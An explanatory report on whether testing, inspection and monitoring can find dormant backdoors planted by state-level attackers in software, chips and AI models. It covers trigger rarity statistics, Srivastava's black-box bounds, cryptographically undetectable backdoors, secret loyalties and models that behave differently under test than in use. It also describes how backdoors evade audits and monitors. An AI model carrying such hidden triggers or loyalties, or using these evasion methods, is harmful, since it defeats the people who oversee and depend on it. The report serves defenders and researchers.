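# Detecting dormant attacks by state-level adversaries: what testing and monitoring can and cannot find

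## What a dormant attack is and what a defender would need to show

A dormant attack is a harmful change to software, a chip or an AI model that has no visible effect until a particular condition arises. Until then, the system works normally and passes its tests. This is an old problem in computer security, and it grew as governments came to depend on parts and code from long chains of commercial suppliers. It has taken a new form with AI models, because their behaviour comes from training on huge collections of data and engineers cannot determine it by reading code line by line.

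A stronger claim is that no testing or monitoring will find the change in time if a capable government is behind it. This may be right, but it depends on several assumptions and combines a few separate questions that a defender might want answered.

### Trigger, payload and condition

Somebody could train a German-to-English translation model to produce French whenever a business letter contains one fixed Latin phrase. The phrase is the trigger, the condition that switches on the hidden behaviour. The French text is the payload, which is what the hidden behaviour does. A backdoor is a trigger and payload that somebody put there on purpose. When a letter doesn't contain the phrase, the switch to French is dormant behaviour, meaning the model can do it but doesn't. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a research model with this kind of harmless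 Latin trigger.

To work as intended, the phrase has to be a rare observable condition, meaning that tests and everyday letters seldom or never contain it, but it reaches the model when it does occur. The day a customer's merger collapses, for example, would be useless as a trigger unless a date, a name or some other trace of the event appeared in a letter. A trigger that never occurs would escape testing but would also be useless to the attacker. TrojAI, a US research programme on hidden triggers in AI, adds that the attacker should be able to produce the trigger at will, or that it should occur naturally only when the attacker already knows what the system ought to do.

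The condition that triggers a dormant attack can be something other than a phrase. The US Defense Science Board (2017), which advises the Pentagon, looked at tampering with the electronics in weapons. It named location, time, temperature, vibration, sound and the responses of connected equipment among the possible triggers for a failure, and concluded that nobody could ever list or test every combination.

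*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a general definition of a trigger for AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf. The trigger is a yes-or-no function T(x, e, m, h), where x is the current input, e is the surroundings (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), m is the stored memory, and h is the harness, which is the software that supplies the model with tools, passwords and permissions. The system follows the malicious policy when T = 1 and the benign one when T = 0. Someone who tests the model in a chat window varies only x, so their prompts cannot create a condition that depends on a company's email system or on last month's saved notes.

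### What a government adds

State-level adversaries differ from other attackers mainly in scale and patience. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale of attackers that RAND, a US research organisation, first published in 2024. The lowest level is one person with some professional skill, a few days and $1,000. The highest is about 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion, decades of accumulated access, and expertise ahead of anything public. The second-highest is an operation with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. The leading cyber powers can run more than a hundred operations of that size a year, but only a handful of the largest. RAND designed the scale around theft, so it indicates an attacker's resources but does not measure skill at planting backdoors.

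Access to suppliers also matters, but more for hardware attacks than for software ones. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks through the software supply chain as feasible for nearly everyone, including amateurs. Hardware tampering was the exception because it requires physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long presence on the ground, which weaker attackers lack.

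The attacker also has to know the target. The Defense Science Board describes malicious insertion as a sequence that starts with intelligence on a system and its suppliers and can take years to reach its effect. According to the Board, commercial parts are comparatively easy to reach, but the attacker can't predict which weapons they will end up in. A part made for one weapon is harder to reach but allows a far more precise attack.

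In that trade-off, a government can choose a narrow trigger. A criminal usually needs many victims, and a trigger that fires for many victims will eventually be seen by someone who investigates. A government may care about only one ministry or one type of radar, so it can use a trigger that nothing else will ever set off. It also has more to lose from exposure. In *AI Integrity*, a policy study of backdoors in AI, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider governments the most likely source of such attacks. They name the risk of being identified, with the diplomatic damage and possible retaliation that would follow, as the main deterrent.

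Planted backdoors are not necessarily the usual method. The Defense Science Board found little evidence that anyone had successfully planted one in US weapons, and it thought an attacker's cheapest and safest route might well be to exploit an existing flaw. However, somebody may fix that flaw before the attacker needs it.

### What a backdoor is easily mistaken for

Ordinary bugs are the hardest to tell apart from backdoors, because the behaviour can be identical. Suppose the translation model's training data happened to include many letters from French-speaking universities with Latin mottoes at the top. The model might then switch to French when a letter contains a motto, with the same trigger and payload as the backdoor but without an attacker. Microsoft made the same point about language models when it announced a tool for finding backdoors in 2026, saying that both innocent and malicious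 failures can produce behaviour that looks normal in most cases and changes under specific conditions. Conversely, the Defense Science Board judges that a well-made insertion may look like a design flaw when its effects finally appear.

A dormant attack differs from an accidental flaw in who made the change and what they meant by it. No amount of output from the system can establish either. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) leave accidental flaws out of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards institute's catalogue of attacks on AI. That is sensible for a catalogue, but a defender with a misbehaving system does not know in advance whether the cause is an attack or an accident. The word "backdoor" has also been used loosely, and Thomas and Francillon (2018) complained in *Backdoors* that neither researchers nor the press had a rigorous definition of it.

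Prompt injection is easier to distinguish from a dormant attack. In a prompt injection, text from an untrusted source is joined to the instructions of someone the system is supposed to obey. For example, a letter to be translated might contain a line in small type telling the translator to reply in French. An unmodified model may well follow that instruction. The Latin phrase contains no instruction, so a clean copy of the model would translate it and carry on. Comparing the suspect model with a clean copy, where one exists, will therefore usually distinguish the two attacks.

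An in-between case arises when an agent saves the smuggled instruction in its memory and loads it again a month later. The rule is then dormant in the full sense, although nobody has changed the model. Matsuoka accepts the term "contextual backdoor" for this case but insists on stating where the rule is stored, because replacing the model would not remove it. Matsuoka also distinguishes backdoors in a model from two more familiar problems, ordinary malware in the files that come with the model and a hosting company that keeps what its customers type. Either can cause a leak that looks much the same from outside.

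A bias that varies with the subject is also conditional behaviour, and people sometimes call it a backdoor, but its condition is common. Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic political bias as the least worrying form of tampering because it shows up consistently, so an evaluator can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. They acknowledge that it is harder to agree on what would count as neutral. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, however. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes earlier demonstrations in which the trigger was a whole topic rather than a fixed phrase. If the topic is obscure enough, a bias about it is as hard to find by chance as a backdoor triggered by an obscure phrase.

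Last, a model may misbehave without an outsider having caused it. Banerjee and Aarne treat this separately, as the case of an AI system whose training gave it goals its developers didn't intend. Such a model might behave well under test and badly elsewhere, which would look like a dormant attack even though nobody holds a trigger for it. A secret loyalty lies between this and a backdoor. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines it as an undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests, which somebody caused on purpose. That actor could be a government. The model would need no trigger phrase because it would pursue those interests whenever it had an opportunity, so a search for a rare trigger could miss the loyalty completely.

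### Three questions a defender can ask

A defender may ask whether a system is compromised, whether a particular input is a trigger, or whether harm has occurred. An answer to one of these questions rarely answers the others, though people often treat it as if it did.

Defenders test and inspect a system to find out whether it is compromised, mostly before anyone relies on it. In black-box testing, the examiner judges the system only by its outputs on chosen inputs. One letter that comes back in French is enough to show that something is wrong, but a thousand good English translations are weaker evidence that nothing is, and how weak depends on the chance that one of those letters contained the trigger phrase. White-box inspection means examining the code, the circuit, the internal activity or the weights, which are the tables of numbers a model acquires in training. A scanner, such as the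 Microsoft tool, inspects a model in this way and returns a verdict. The Microsoft tool's designers required it to work without any assumption about the trigger or the payload, since a real defender would know neither.

A monitor, which is a tool or person watching the system in use, judges whether a given input is a trigger. *LoRAScan*, for example, looks for triggering prompts by checking for spikes of internal activity in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a larger model. A confirmed hit also shows that the system contains a dormant attack, but a long run without hits doesn't rule one out, because the trigger may not have arrived yet. A detector of this sort may therefore be very good at flagging the letters that contain the Latin phrase but no help to a buyer who has to decide today whether to install the model.

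Detecting harm is a separate task that requires monitoring outputs, network traffic and the state of whatever the system can change. Finding harm does not prove there is a backdoor, since a clean model that obeyed an instruction slipped into its input can do the same damage. A backdoor also does not necessarily lead to harm. Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold for a secret to leak through an AI agent: the agent can reach the secret, the trigger has arrived, the agent has authority to act, there is a route out, and the attacker can receive and decode what is sent.

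This is the reasoning behind containment, which means limiting what a system can reach or do. Containment makes the answers to the three questions matter less without providing any of them, and it works even if nobody ever recognises the attack. A model on an isolated machine cannot send anything to the attacker, whatever its weights contain. But it can still give its users a bad translation, and isolation does not prevent the harm if they act on it.

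### The argument that nobody could find it

With those distinctions in place, the case for undetectability comes down to five premises:

1. The attacker chooses the condition.
2. Away from that condition, the system behaves like a clean one.
3. Tests almost never contain the condition.
4. Inspection cannot reliably reveal the backdoor.
5. When the condition occurs, no monitor is present, or none recognises what is happening.

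If the first three hold, black-box testing has almost no chance of finding the attack. The fourth rules out the other way of checking a system before use, and the fifth removes the last chance to detect the attack as it happens. All five are matters of degree and any of them can fail, so each needs its own evidence. They also conflict, because a narrower trigger is less likely to be met by a tester but makes it harder for the attacker to ensure that the target meets it.

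Attackers have the least control over the condition when they work from outside. Banerjee and Aarne point out that someone who spreads poisoned text across the internet cannot tell whether it will survive a developer's filters or have the intended effect. Even a backdoor that works may respond to more inputs than the attacker planned. Microsoft found that incomplete or garbled versions of a trigger often worked too.

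Researchers usually use attack success rate to measure whether a backdoor works, and clean accuracy to measure whether the model behaves normally without the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) studies small models trained to agree with a user's wrong answer when a set phrase precedes the question. Attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the phrase on which the model does this, and it is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of other prompts that the model answers correctly. A stealthy backdoor leaves it unchanged, at about 0.88 in these models. But two models with the same clean accuracy can still behave differently on odd prompts that no benchmark includes. Microsoft's researchers exploited such a difference. When they prompted backdoored models in an unusual way, the models tended to reproduce pieces of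 the data that had created the backdoor.

Tests seldom contain the trigger condition, almost by design. Vassilev and colleagues define a trigger as something that must be rare in normal operation, because users would otherwise grow suspicious. One of Khilar's trigger phrases is four tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. That makes about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences, which would take about 185,000 years to try at a million per second. But this estimate applies only to a tester who guesses blindly and needs an exact match. A law firm that tested the translation model on its own correspondence, for example, would use far more Latin than any standard benchmark contains.

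Hardware is the hardest case for inspection. According to the National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019), a single component may hold a billion transistors, a handful of bad ones could be enough to undermine a device, and finding even one of them is unlikely. It is less clear that inspection would fail on AI models. In Khilar's worked example, a method that read only the weights ranked "ledger", a piece of the real trigger, first among all 49,152 tokens, although an attacker who knows the method can suppress the signal. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tests whether backdoors with different triggers and payloads share an internal mechanism. If they do, an inspector could look for that mechanism without having to guess the trigger.

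Some monitors look for internal activity unlike anything seen in normal use. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that these monitors could miss a backdoor acquired early in training if it uses the same components as the model's normal behaviour. A monitor can still catch the attack without recognising the trigger if it can recognise the payload. For example, someone reading only a translation that should be in English would notice a switch to French without knowing which phrase caused it, but would not notice one altered figure in otherwise faultless English.

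## How much a clean test record can prove

Testers can calculate their chance of finding the attack from how rare its trigger is among their test inputs and how many tests they run. Engineers have used this calculation for aircraft software, and surgeons use it for complications they haven't seen yet. It works well for rare accidents, but less well when an attacker decides when the rare event happens.

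### The chance of missing the trigger

Let ε (epsilon) be the chance that one test contains the trigger. One test misses it with probability 1 − ε, so m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. For small ε this is very close to e^(−mε), so the chance of missing the trigger depends almost entirely on the product mε, the trigger exposure. The tester misses the trigger about 90% of the time at an exposure of 0.1, 37% at an exposure of 1, and 5% at an exposure of 3.

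Suppose the tester will accept a chance η (eta) of failing to find the trigger. They need (1 − ε)^m to be at most η, and since (1 − ε)^m never exceeds e^(−mε), ln(1/η)/ε tests are enough. For 95% confidence, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so about 3/ε tests are enough. The last row below shows the result for a tester who guesses blindly at the four-token phrase from the previous section.

| Chance that a test contains the trigger | Tests for 95% confidence | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
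|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 6 × 10¹⁸ | about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 550 million years |

Raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that a one-in-1,000 trigger requires 2,996 tests for 95% confidence and 4,606 for 99%. A trigger ten times rarer requires ten times as many tests at any confidence level.

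So finding a one-in-a-billion trigger takes a very large number of tests but isn't hopeless, at least in software that runs quickly on many machines. But the figures in the table apply only if the tester recognises the payload whenever it appears. A program that checks the language of each translation will detect one that comes out in French, but not one with a single altered figure. If a check catches only one payload in ten, the tester needs ten times as many tests.

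The tests also have to be independent. Ten thousand prompts made by rewording 100 templates may provide little more evidence than 100 tests if the trigger is something the templates leave out. A trigger based on a date is even harder to detect. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them after a firmware update with a built-in delay of several months. During that delay, ε was zero for any test of an updated printer with its clock set correctly.

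### What no failures in n tests means

A defender usually has a clean record and wants to know how rare the trigger must be. If the trigger turned up in a share p of inputs, n tests would all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, which is the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have performed a procedure on more than 30 patients without a disaster.

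If a law firm has checked 10,000 translated letters and found nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 letters in 10,000 contain a trigger. That still allows for almost 300 in the firm's next million letters, and the limit holds only if those letters resemble the ones it checked.

Three in 10,000 is an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such cautious limits can also backfire when used in later decisions, and that it is better to state existing beliefs and update them.

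For a possible backdoor, what a clean test record proves then depends on what one believes about ε. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, the developer of an AI coding assistant starts out 50% sure that it is malicious, and assumes that a malicious one would write insecure code 1% of the time. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that it is malicious fall below 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues call this the naïve safety case because it assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests and in use.

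This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that a malicious assistant misbehaves on 1% of inputs. If it misbehaved on only one input in 100,000, it would pass the same 1,000 tests 99% of the time, and a developer who initially put the chance of malice at 50% would lower it only to 49.8%. Passing 1,000 tests is therefore very weak evidence that nobody has planted a backdoor in a model, unless there is reason to think the trigger is common.

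### What reliability engineers worked out in 1993

Aviation faced this problem long before AI did. The usual requirement for critical equipment on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

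*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines whether testing could show that a system meets its reliability requirement. In its example, the system's probability of failing during a ten-hour flight may be at most one in a billion, which gives an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side, and a single failure is too few for a decent estimate.

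The flight controls Butler and Finelli considered handle about ten inputs a second, so a billion hours of operation contain an enormous number of inputs. They allowed an exception for a system that received one input a month and took a tenth of a second to test on each, which would need only 16 days of testing. They set this aside because flight controls receive inputs far more often, but a ministry's translation model might fit the exception. It may handle a few hundred letters a day, while testers can run thousands of copies of it around the clock. This is why the one-in-a-billion row of the table comes to weeks instead of centuries.

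Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that the program will run for a further t hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours there is an even chance of another 1,000, and about a 9% chance of another 10,000. To expect a billion hours without a failure, the observer must first watch a billion clean hours or start with a strong belief that the program is sound. With such a belief, the testing adds almost nothing to the observer's confidence.

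A supplier's good reputation is limited evidence that its next product will be sound. After n sound products in a row, a customer who began with no opinion of the supplier should put the chance that the next one is sound at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten sound products, that chance is 11/12, or about 92%.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use a more cautious method. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend and accepts the worst answer consistent with them. Suppose an assessor is 50% sure that a system never fails and has no view about how often it fails otherwise. After a large number k of clean tests, the worst case under their formula is an 83% chance that the next k uses will also be clean. More testing increases k but does not change the 83%. The worst case comes from a failure rate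 slightly below one in k, because a system with that rate passes all k tests fairly often but is likely to fail soon afterwards.

Comparing products from several suppliers does not get around this limit, because showing that the products fail independently would itself take too much testing. Butler and Finelli considered three separately written programs that vote on each answer. If each failed once in 100,000 hours and they failed independently, two would fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But if the true rate of joint failures were one in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show none, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict.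 A state-level adversary might also have compromised two of the suppliers.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument and concluded that it mostly still held. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt now concerned the test equipment, especially whether the program that judges the answers is reliable. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They wrote that the limit depends on the system and on how much somebody will pay.

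All of this work concerns accidental failures, in which ordinary use triggers faults in the program at some steady rate. That rate can be very low. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. But an attacker with a trigger can send it on the day they need it, so a low failure rate in the past doesn't indicate when the attack will cause its first failure.

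### Srivastava's bounds

Srivastava's paper deals with this difference between tests and use. It asks how badly a tester can misjudge the risk of a system once people rely on it. The symbols are:

- ε, the largest share of test inputs that can contain the trigger
- δ (delta), the smallest share of inputs in real use that contain it
- ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, the average loss on an input without the trigger and on one with it, on a scale from 0 to 1
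- L, the difference between ℓ₁ and ℓ₀
- m, the number of tests

If a share p of the inputs in use contain the trigger, the risk is the average loss, pℓ₁ + (1 − p)ℓ₀. A passive tester draws m random inputs from the test collection, looks at the outputs and estimates that risk. Srivastava compares a clean model with a backdoored one that behaves identically away from the trigger. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error on at least one of the two models is no smaller than

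(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose a backdoored translation model is always wrong when a letter contains the Latin phrase and always right otherwise, so L = 1. The phrase appears in one in 100,000 test letters but in one in ten of the letters the customer sends, and the tester checks 10,000 letters. The clean model has a risk of 0 and the backdoored one 0.1. The bound is (0.1/4) × 0.905, or about 0.023, so the tester's estimate must be off by at least that much on average for at least one of the two models. With 300,000 test letters, the bound falls to about 0.001.

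If no test contains the phrase, the two models produce the same record, so the tester has to give them the same estimate even though their real risks differ by δL. The factor of 1/4 understates the error in this case, because the best possible estimate is halfway between the two risks and is wrong by δL/2. The gap between ε and δ can also arise without an attacker. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that engineers tested mostly on dry roads and then sold to someone who lives in the snow.

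A good tester wouldn't keep drawing letters at random, though. They would notice something odd about one answer and follow it up. For such an adaptive tester, who chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, Srivastava proves a different bound:

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

Here the trigger inputs are scattered at random over everything the tester could type. Each new query has the same chance ε of hitting one, however cleverly the tester picks it, and the tester learns nothing from a miss about where to look next. The chance of any hit in m queries is therefore at most mε, which is 10% in the example.

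The bound itself, however, is only about 0.000002 with the same numbers, roughly 10,000 times smaller than the passive bound, because it no longer contains δ. If the triggers are scattered at random, ordinary use will hit them about as rarely as tests do, so the average risk that the tester misses is also tiny.

A trigger can be common in use yet rare for a tester who may try any input only if somebody on the user's side knows where the triggers are. Srivastava achieves this with a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Whoever supplies the inputs in use holds the key and can put a trigger in every one. A tester who has neither the key nor any means of running the function can't construct a trigger in a realistic amount of time. Because scattering triggers at random cannot, on average, make δ much larger than ε, Srivastava calls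 the gap between them computational, meaning that it depends on limits to the tester's computing power. The result also assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved.

That seems stronger than necessary for the attack in this example. Suppose the attacker picks a random four-token phrase and ensures that the target's letters contain it. The phrase is then common in real use, but a tester can only learn it from outside the model by guessing. With 10,000 guesses, the tester will almost certainly miss it, even with unlimited computing power. Srivastava's averaging argument doesn't cover this case because it fixes the pattern of real use before anyone has chosen the trigger. Cryptography matters more when the tester can also look inside the model.

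These are worst-case results, as Srivastava says. They show that a system could defeat black-box testing in this way, but not how many real systems do.

### Behaviour close to the trigger

Both bounds require the backdoored model to match the clean one exactly on every input without the trigger. Srivastava's extension for "partial leakage" keeps this requirement but relaxes how much the two models' outputs must differ when the trigger is present.

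Trained models sometimes misbehave without the exact trigger. As noted earlier, Microsoft found that garbled triggers often work, and Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured a similar effect in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained models of three sizes to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action in favour of one politician, and to act as normal assistants otherwise. In conversations that looked similar but lacked the right condition, the models misbehaved up to 1 time in 40. The rate was at most 1 in 100 when the conversation concerned a different politician.

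One in 40 is a very large ε. A tester who knew how to write those near-miss conversations would need only about 120 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. The true rate may be a bit lower, because all the errors that Lamerton and Roger found when they checked the AI judge by hand were false alarms. An attacker can also reduce the leak by training the model on counterexamples. A version trained without them misbehaved in 22% of the near misses, compared with 1.5% for a model of the same size trained with them. Even the models trained with counterexamples leaked, though, and this is probably the weakest point in applying the theorems to real models. But a tester can benefit from the leak only by searching in roughly the right area.

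### Average risk and the single target

The other problem with the bounds is that they measure error in the average risk, which can be tiny even when an attack would do serious harm. Suppose a translation service handles a billion letters a year and an attacker wants to alter one of them, a draft treaty. The average risk is one in a billion, so a tester who reports a risk of zero is wrong by one part in a billion. By Srivastava's measure that is an excellent estimate, even though it misses an attack that could lead a ministry to sign an altered treaty.

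Average risk is a useful measure for a fault that does moderate harm to many people. In a single-target attack, nearly all the harm falls on one input, and including everyone else's harmless letters in the average makes the risk look small. One remedy is to calculate the risk separately for each customer. Littlewood and Strigini argued that a program's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment, and that it can differ a great deal from one user to another. If the ministry sends 200 letters a year, the treaty is one in 200 of the letters used to calculate the ministry's risk.

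Another remedy is to replace the average risk per query with other measures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries and then let them answer billions a day. Its measures include the worst-query risk (the chance of harm on the single most dangerous query) and the aggregate risk (the chance that at least one answer in deployment is harmful). In the treaty example, if the backdoor works every time, both are 100%, while the average stays at one in a billion.

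Jones and colleagues also found a way to forecast these risks from small tests. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even when that is very unlikely, and extrapolate from the ten highest estimates. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. This is impressive for ordinary misbehaviour, where the probability declines gradually from the worst queries to the others, but a sharp trigger may produce no gradual decline to extrapolate from. The method also requires the test queries to come from the same distribution as real ones, a match the attacker of the treaty avoids.

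### What a tester gains by knowing the target

ε depends on the tests as much as on the trigger. A tester who can guess whom the attacker is targeting can raise ε by choosing different tests.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes a version of this for ordinary safety testing. Testers sort the conditions of use into classes and re-weight the results by how common each class is in reality.

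*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a scheme that lets testers run far more tests on a rare class of inputs than real use contains and still get a fair overall figure. For a suspected backdoor, the extra tests are more useful than the overall figure. If the suspected target is a foreign ministry, half the tests of a translation service can be diplomatic letters, even though such letters are a tiny share of what it translates.

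Lamerton and Roger tested how much this sort of knowledge helps. They questioned their models in five ways, making 30 attempts for each combination of method, model and level of knowledge. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured found nothing in 3,150 attempts, even when they knew the condition that triggered the behaviour. Those who knew the politician's name got the model to reveal its preference in up to 17% of attempts, and simply asking was the most successful method. The best rate was only 3% for models whose harmful training examples had been mixed into a much larger amount of ordinary data.

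By the rule of three, no hits in 30 attempts rules out only a hit rate above about 10% for any one method and model. The attempts were also not fully independent, because they were ten prompts used three times each. Giving the auditor more information also produced false alarms. When an automated auditor was told both the politician and the condition, the smallest model appeared loyal in 40% of conversations, but a copy without the loyalty training appeared loyal in 70%.

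A list of likely triggers can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a tester draws up 10,000 plausible ones, such as the names of ministries, negotiators and treaties, and the dates of coming summits. If the real trigger is on the list, trying each entry once will find it, provided that the entry reproduces the whole trigger condition and the tester recognises the payload. Random testing would take about 3 billion tests to have a 95% chance of finding a one-in-a-billion trigger. If the trigger is not on the list, repeating the listed tests will not find it. A tester who is 30% sure that the list contains the trigger therefore has at most a 30% chance of finding it that way, however often they run through the list.

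## What can be proved about inspecting a model or its inputs

The limits on sampling apply to a tester who sees only outputs. A buyer who has the weights can do more, because whatever recognises the trigger must be somewhere in them. Theorists have shown that whether a defender can find it depends largely on how much computing power the defender has.

### Cohen's virus and Thompson's compiler

The oldest result in this area is about computer viruses, programs that spread by infecting other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued that no procedure can correctly decide whether any given program is a virus. If such a procedure, D, existed, someone could write a program that runs D on itself, then does nothing if D answers "virus" and infects other programs if D answers "not a virus". D's answer would be wrong in either case.

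This rules out a detector that always gives an answer and is always right, but not one that sometimes raises false alarms or answers "unsure". It also doesn't make any particular virus hard to find. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) called defence infeasible in "large classes of systems" but also proposed several defences.

The argument also doesn't carry over well to AI models. It only works for programs that can run any other program, including their own detector, with no time limit. A translation model with a maximum input length does a limited amount of arithmetic on each letter it translates, and it can receive only finitely many different letters. Someone with unlimited time could try them all. In practice this would take too long, so the more useful theorems about models concern what a defender can do in a realistic amount of time.

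A compiler turns the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that adds a backdoor during this step, including when it compiles a new copy of itself, although its own source code is clean. Thompson concluded, in a passage reprinted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code. Tampering at lower levels, such as the microcode inside a processor, would be even harder to detect.

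Reading the source code misses this backdoor, but it is present in the compiled program, and someone who examines the machine code may find it. Engineers can also check for it with diverse double-compiling, which means rebuilding the compiler from its source with the help of an unrelated compiler and checking that the result is identical. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends this for AI too, because the tools that turn a finished model into a running program can insert a backdoor into a clean design. It adds that software for mathematically proving properties of a model stalls on models with billions of weights.

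### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied what a customer can check when someone else has trained the model. The supplier keeps a secret key, and anyone who has it can make a small change to any input and get the output they want, which makes these backdoors more flexible than one triggered by a fixed Latin phrase. In their example, a bank buys a loan-approval model, and the supplier sells applicants a tiny adjustment to the requested amount that guarantees approval.

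A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

Their general result covers every kind of classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), but it applies only to a customer with black-box access. Without the key, the customer cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing some triggering inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which much of cryptography also assumes. It doesn't need the trapdoor that Srivastava's result requires.

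Someone who reads the weights might notice a suspicious mechanism, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to disguise this backdoor there. That person would still be unable to produce an input that triggers it, but noticing the mechanism could be enough for a buyer who only has to decide whether to install the model.

In the narrower result, the backdoor is hidden even from a customer who has the network's weights, design and training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption. For the other kind, the proof assumes that it is hard to find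 a group of points, all linked to one another, hidden among points that are linked at random.

The supplier in this result runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer could check both the method and the data and still receive a backdoored model, as with Thompson's compiler. However, anyone who sees one triggering input beside its original can then trigger the backdoor on any other input, a weakness the black-box backdoor lacks. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Most real networks start with random weights and then adjust them all in training, and it was an open question whether the backdoor could survive that.

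*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2024 extension of the earlier results to a class of neural networks and language models, which needs a much stronger cryptographic assumption. The paper itself studies backdoors in deep networks that are hidden statistically, so extra computing power would not help a defender who has the weights. In *Lecture 17*, notes from an MIT course given in April 2026, Alam and Saalmann still described the white-box results as covering "a limited class of models".

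### Checking one input at run time

These results all concern a defender who has a model but no particular input to examine. A defender watching a model in use may have an easier task, because the attacker has to send the trigger at some point. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls the first task static detection and the second dynamic detection.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) defines dynamic detection as a game involving functions that answer yes or no, such as a filter that decides whether a letter is urgent. The ordinary function and the backdoored one must both come from the same known class.

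1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an ordinary function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger. It may differ from the ordinary function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the ordinary function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger.
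5. The defender, who can examine the function in full, accepts or rejects the input.

Guessing wins half the time, and a class of functions is defendable if some method wins nearly always. The trigger has to be random because the attacker could otherwise cheat by choosing an "ordinary" function that already had an exception at the trigger and a "backdoored" one with its exception somewhere else. In either case, the defender would see a function with one exception and an input other than that exception.

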